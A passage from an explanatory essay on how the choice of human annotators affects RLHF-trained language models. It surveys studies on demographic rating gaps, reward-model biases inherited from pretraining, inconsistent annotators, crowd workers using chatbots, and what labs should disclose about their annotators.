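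These gaps are modest. A difference of 0.29 points is about 7% of the range of the 1-to-5 scale. The analysis also accounted for differences between comments but apparently not for each person having rated about 50 of them, so a few unusual raters in a small group could create an apparent group difference. Participants overall agreed only weakly about offensiveness, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.29.

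*Beyond Demographics* (2025) raises a related problem with the work of some earlier researchers, who found that demographic details helped to predict people's labels but never checked whether knowing which individual had made each label would work as well. An outsider who knew that a lab's annotators were mostly young Americans would know something about their likely judgements, but not enough to predict them.

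It is also hard to tell from ratings who the annotators were. White participants' average ratings correlated with the Reddit dataset's original scores at 0.66, and Black and Asian participants' at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens infer that the original annotators were probably white. They may be right, but a sample that matches the US population has far more white people, so white participants' averages would be less noisy and would correlate better with almost any other set of scores.

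*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is a study of people's preferences between chatbots. Its 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries and held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale.

The models' rankings changed with the participants' location. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because random groups of 100 people also ranked the leading models quite differently.

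Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small group choose one model for everybody. Models chosen by 100 American men tended to suit the US sample less well than models chosen by 100 representative Americans. Models chosen by white participants tended to suit the US sample as a whole better than a representative group's choices did, but suited non-white participants worse. A lab that tracked only average satisfaction would have counted the white participants' choices as an improvement.

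No model suited everyone. The most popular one was American participants' first choice about 45% of the time, while picking at random from four answers would have given 25%. But PRISM compared finished models, so it can't show whether feedback from different annotators would have produced a different model.

### What survives training

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. They then trained seven open models on the ratings of one group at a time, using the same number of ratings for each group. They used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to fit preferences without a separate reward model.

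The researchers estimated that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating rather than the size of the gap in points.

After training, the differences between models were about three to five percentage points:

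| Change in the training data | Difference between the resulting models |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity 0.035 lower |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness 0.049 higher |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness 0.046 higher |
| Five-point scale instead of a yes-or-no scale | Toxicity 0.044 lower |
| Every rating instead of the majority's | Toxicity 0.084 lower |
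| Every rating instead of only unanimous ones | Toxicity 0.203 lower |

The effects appeared only in the quality that the annotators had rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness, and training on liberals' emotional-awareness ratings had no significant effect on toxicity.

Black and conservative participants rated the original answers more generously for emotional awareness, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Perhaps their ratings changed the models less because these participants were already satisfied. The scores also came from another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Black or conservative users might disagree with it about which answers lack emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues therefore showed that the choice of annotators changed the models, but they did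 not show whose feedback made the models better.

How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than whether they used ratings from men or women. The amount of data may be part of the reason, since annotators disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers and keeping only unanimous ratings left about 260 of the 1,761. But the amount of data can't fully explain the weak result for majority votes, because averaging the ratings also leaves one label per answer, and it reduced toxicity almost as much as keeping every rating. A lab could hire a diverse group of annotators and still lose much of the information in their disagreements by taking a majority vote.

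A lab can also lose those differences before annotators choose between answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), led by Meta researchers, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that preferences varied widely within each country. The 21 models it tested gave much more uniform answers, which in English matched only 41% of people's preferences. For instance, if a user mentions a bereavement, some people would like a reply that draws on their faith and others would like a secular one. If every answer on offer is secular, annotators can't express a preference for a religious one, whoever they are.

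Zhang and colleagues tested how this affects training. With ordinary sets of answers, fine-tuning moved models towards a chosen set of values barely more often than chance. When they prompted a model to write four answers that represented diverse values, fine-tuning succeeded about 70–90% of the time. The experiments show what a model can learn from its training data, but they don't show what human annotators would have taught it, because GPT-4o made the choices.

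### The model the lab starts with

Annotators don't start with a blank slate. In the standard mathematics of RLHF, the trained model's preference between two answers depends on both its original preference and the reward:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(β × difference in reward)

Here β sets how far the reward can move the model from its starting point. Suppose a model is four times as likely to answer "freedom" as "love" when asked for the greatest thing in the world, and the reward model scores "love" one point higher. If β is 1, the odds of "freedom" over "love" fall from 4 to about 1.5, so "freedom" is still the more likely answer.

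Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that this starting model also affects the reward. The paper examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. The Llama models tended to favour words about individual achievement, while the Gemma models tended to favour words about relationships. One developer had used the same preference data for both, and its Llama version still gave its top scores to variations on "freedom", while its Gemma version preferred "love".

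The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical comparisons. The gap narrowed as they added data, and about 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. A gap remained for a third starting model, Qwen, even with that much data. Another team's models still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons, though its training method may preserve more of the original model.

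A frontier lab can afford far more comparisons than this experiment used, so its annotators may have more influence. But Christian and colleagues trained only small models and tested one-word answers, and the underlying differences between Llama and Gemma seemed to grow with model size. We can't tell how much influence a lab's annotators had from how many there were.

Two other studies support the same conclusion. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built from, whatever preference data they were trained on. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) reports that reward models consistently match some social groups' opinions better than others', and that the order of the groups is similar across models. The choice of reward model, however, had the largest effect on how well it matched people's opinions overall. An outsider who found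 such a bias in a lab's model would be wrong to assume that the annotators had caused it.

### Answers that may not be the annotator's own

The evidence so far assumes that annotators' choices reflect their opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the choices often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer a question on which they have no settled view, and may answer differently a few months later. Annotators may also interpret a word like "helpful" differently, with one looking for information and another for emotional support.

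Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two datasets, including PRISM. When they removed the least consistent annotators, the majority judgment about whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing people at random would also change some close votes, so inconsistency may not explain all of the 18.6%. Still, a lab that published its annotators' ages and nationalities would omit something important if it didn't also report whether they gave the same answer twice.

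An annotator can also pass the question to a chatbot. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* describes an experiment, apparently from 2023, in which 161 people on Prolific summarised scientific abstracts. The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish summaries people had written before chatbots were common from summaries by ChatGPT and GPT-4. Using the classifier, they estimated that 33% to 35% of the new summaries came from AI, depending on the method of counting.

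Detectors of AI text make mistakes, so the researchers checked the results against records of copying and pasting, which the classifier had not used. The classifier labelled 55% of the summaries with pasted text as AI-written, compared with 9% of the others. This difference makes the estimate more believable, though some people may have pasted text for reasons unrelated to AI.

In a second experiment, with 720 people, the researchers tried to discourage AI use. Asking people directly not to use it and showing the abstract as an image, so that they couldn't copy the text, cut the estimated rate of AI use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking people afterwards whether they had used AI was a poor check, since only 11 of the 31 people identified as AI users by the researchers' strictest criteria admitted it.

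The AI-written summaries kept more of the important keywords, but they were also much more alike. That similarity may be acceptable when a lab wants a good summary, but not when it wants to know how people's opinions differ. If a third of the annotators in every group copied the same chatbot's ratings, a gap of 0.29 points between two groups would shrink to about 0.19.

These figures can't show how often annotators for frontier labs use AI today. Chatbots have improved a lot since 2023, which makes them more tempting to use, but vendors such as Mercor now record workers' screens. Summarising is also unusually easy to hand over to a chatbot. AI use may be harder to detect in preference comparisons, because choosing between two responses leaves no text for a detector to examine.

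Whether the result still counts as human feedback depends on which part of the work the annotator gave to a chatbot. An annotator who uses one to fix the grammar of a rubric has still decided what a good answer needs. But if the annotator asks the chatbot which answer is better, the lab receives the chatbot's preference, and by training on it may be copying a competitor's model without knowing it. A lab that describes its data as human should be able to explain how it checked.

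### What annotators are there to do

How much an annotator's identity should matter depends on what the lab wants from them. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority to decide how the model should behave, much like a jury or a small legislature.

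Suppose a user asks whether the government should introduce rent control. One answer gives the main arguments on both sides, and the other concludes that rent control does more harm than good. An annotator has to choose between them. Coyne is mainly concerned with how labs should design this process, but each role also implies something different about what a lab should disclose:

| Annotator's role | Whom the lab should choose | How it should treat disagreement | What outsiders need to know |
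|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the lab's judgement | People who apply its policy on political questions as its staff would | Correct annotators who depart from the policy | The policy, and how often annotators matched it |
| Give evidence about facts | Economists and others who know the research | Look for the answer on which experts converge | Qualifications, and accuracy on questions with known answers |
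| Give evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | Record how opinion divides | Which population, how the lab sampled it, and the spread of answers |
| Decide what the model should do | A random, representative sample | Settle it by a fair rule, such as a vote, and accept the result | How the lab chose people, what rule it used, and whether it overruled them |

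In the first row, an annotator's politics matter only if they interfere with applying the policy. The lab made the important decision when it wrote the policy, and it remains responsible. In the last row, the result depends entirely on who was chosen, so a lab that kept the choice of people secret would give users no reason to accept the result.

Coyne favours the last role for political controversies, because reasonable people disagree about them and the outcome affects everybody. Coyne would want evidence from people who know the subject on a medicine's dosage, but would mostly let the company choose a chatbot's tone. Labs would therefore need separate annotation processes for different qualities, which would cost more.

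A lab can't claim that its annotators represent the public if it has removed those who disagree with its staff. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT selected for agreement with its staff, while Anthropic in 2022 mostly let annotators interpret its terms themselves, so "human feedback" meant something different in each project. Coyne warns that a company could advertise its annotators' independence while keeping control, and so appear to share the blame for a model's harmful answers. Outsiders can't detect this unless they know how the company chose and instructed its annotators.

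Today's vendors could hardly supply annotators who have the authority Coyne describes, because they choose from whoever applies. Even a workforce of 50,000 wouldn't be representative just because it was large.

### Whether written rules matter more

A lab could reply that it matters less and less who the annotators are. It writes a policy, turns it into rubrics and has an AI model grade most of the answers, so individual annotators have little room to impose their own views. On this view, outsiders should read the policy and rubrics and stop worrying about who applied them.

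Some evidence supports this, besides the experiments in which AI models' comparisons worked about as well as people's. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes an RLHF dataset of 1.25 million prompts with reference answers, which its developers built without human annotators. Coyne also notes that the principles in Constitutional AI are often specific enough to express the designers' preferences, whereas an instruction to avoid harm leaves most of the decision to the annotator.

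Detailed rules probably make annotators' identity matter less for some tasks. Graders of any age or nationality should usually agree on whether an answer tells the user to check for a pulse, which is a criterion in OpenAI's medical rubric. It is harder to write a rule that settles whether a reply about abortion is fair. Ali and colleagues gave participants definitions of the qualities they were rating, and the participants still disagreed about most answers. But those definitions were much less detailed than a lab's instructions, and the researchers counted even a one-point difference as disagreement.

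Rules also have authors, and a lawyer who writes a rubric that a model applies to thousands of answers may have more influence than someone who compares a few hundred answers by hand. Fewer people's identities may matter, but each of those people matters more. Collective Constitutional AI, a variation in which a representative group of outsiders chooses the principles, evidently treats the choice of authors as important.

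The AI grader has to interpret the rules as well. Coyne suggests that it draws on the text it learned from in pre-training, which could reflect community standards, moral reasoning or both. Christian and colleagues found that different starting models can bring different values to the same data. The reference answers in the 1.25-million-prompt dataset presumably came from existing models too, and annotators may have helped train those models.

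None of this evidence shows how much of a current frontier model's behaviour comes from annotators, written rules or AI graders. The 133 million exchanges with people on Anthropic's feedback platforms suggest that the company still finds human work valuable, but they don't show what that work changed. OpenAI found that annotators who hadn't produced InstructGPT's training data also liked the model, but that doesn't show that they would have trained the same one. A lab could test whether the choice of annotators matters by training two copies of a model with the same rules and different annotators, then comparing them.

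### What outsiders can find out by testing

Outsiders can test a finished model without knowing who its annotators were. For many purposes, test results are better evidence about the model than the annotators' identities, since a carefully chosen group of annotators can still produce a bad model. But the results depend heavily on the choice of test.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports tests of 27 reward models. Leading models gave higher scores to text that went against stereotypes about race and religion, but also to text that fitted stereotypes about gender and professions. Because these biases run in opposite directions, their average could be close to zero. Results for the same bias also varied between datasets. Of five models that the researchers studied closely, the one that appeared least biased on one dataset had the strongest gender stereotypes on another.

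Information about annotators would help outsiders decide what to test. If a lab disclosed that nearly everyone who judged its model's answers about old age was under 35, a researcher would know to ask older people about those answers. Information about annotators would also help explain failures. A biased answer might come from the annotators, their instructions, the answers they were shown or the model the lab started with, and each would need a different remedy. A lab can investigate all four causes, but outsiders usually see only the biased answer.

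Labs could provide this information without naming anyone. Zhang and colleagues reported that 3,603 annotators in five countries made 233,319 comparisons for their public dataset and earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They also explained how they generated the answers and checked the annotators' work. Meta had less to lose by describing a research dataset than it would by describing the data behind a commercial model. But Meta had these facts even though it hired the annotators through a data-labelling platform.
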